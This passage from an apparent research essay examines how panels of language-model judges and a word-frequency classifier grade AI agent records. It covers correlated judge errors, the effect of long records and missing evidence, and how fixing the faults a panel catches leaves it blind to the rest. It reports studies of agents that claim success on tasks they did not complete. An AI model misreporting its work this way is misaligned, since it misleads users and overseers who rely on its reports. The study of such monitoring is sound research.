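A different kind of grader may improve a panel more than another language model would. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success on tasks they have not completed. A small classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these cases as the strongest language-model judge for the same amount of human review. The classifier took about a millisecond per record, compared with four seconds for the judge. Combining the two raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. A company would need labelled examples to train such a classifier, and neither method was precise enough to use without human review.

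### How agent records differ from short texts

These results broadly match those on short classification tasks, where judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.4 and the best judge often equalled or beat the panel. The clearest difference is that the most correlated pairs of judges in Kohli's sentence test came from different developers, whereas in Apollo's test, judges within the Claude family shared many errors, as did those within the GPT family. The type of score may explain some of this difference. A family's tendency to discount harm can shift every severity score, but it has little effect on judgments of whether one sentence implies another.

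Longer records could make judges' errors either more or less correlated. If an important step appears somewhere in a 100,000-token record, all the judges may miss it, or each may overlook a different part of the record. *Catching One in Five* reports that its judge was worst at detecting defects that required comparing several turns, such as an order confirmation that referred to an earlier proposal. Researchers could measure the effect of length on a panel by putting the same fault in short and long versions of a record and comparing how often the judges miss it together.

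Missing evidence is harder to notice when grading an agent than when grading a pair of sentences. A customer of the A/B testing service asked why an analysis job had disappeared, and the agent gave a plausible explanation based on the documentation. The real cause was a maintenance update that had restarted the computer, followed by a time limit that no document mentioned. Judges could mark the explanation wrong only because they had the engineer's reply. A panel that graded the explanation before the engineer replied might well have approved it unanimously.

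Traffic also changes in response to the panel. Suppose an agent produces 100 bad outputs per 1,000, and its panel catches 70 of them. If the developers fix every kind of fault that the panel catches, 30 bad outputs remain and the panel accepts them all. The agent has improved from 90% good outputs to 97%, but the panel's true negative rate has fallen from 70% to zero.
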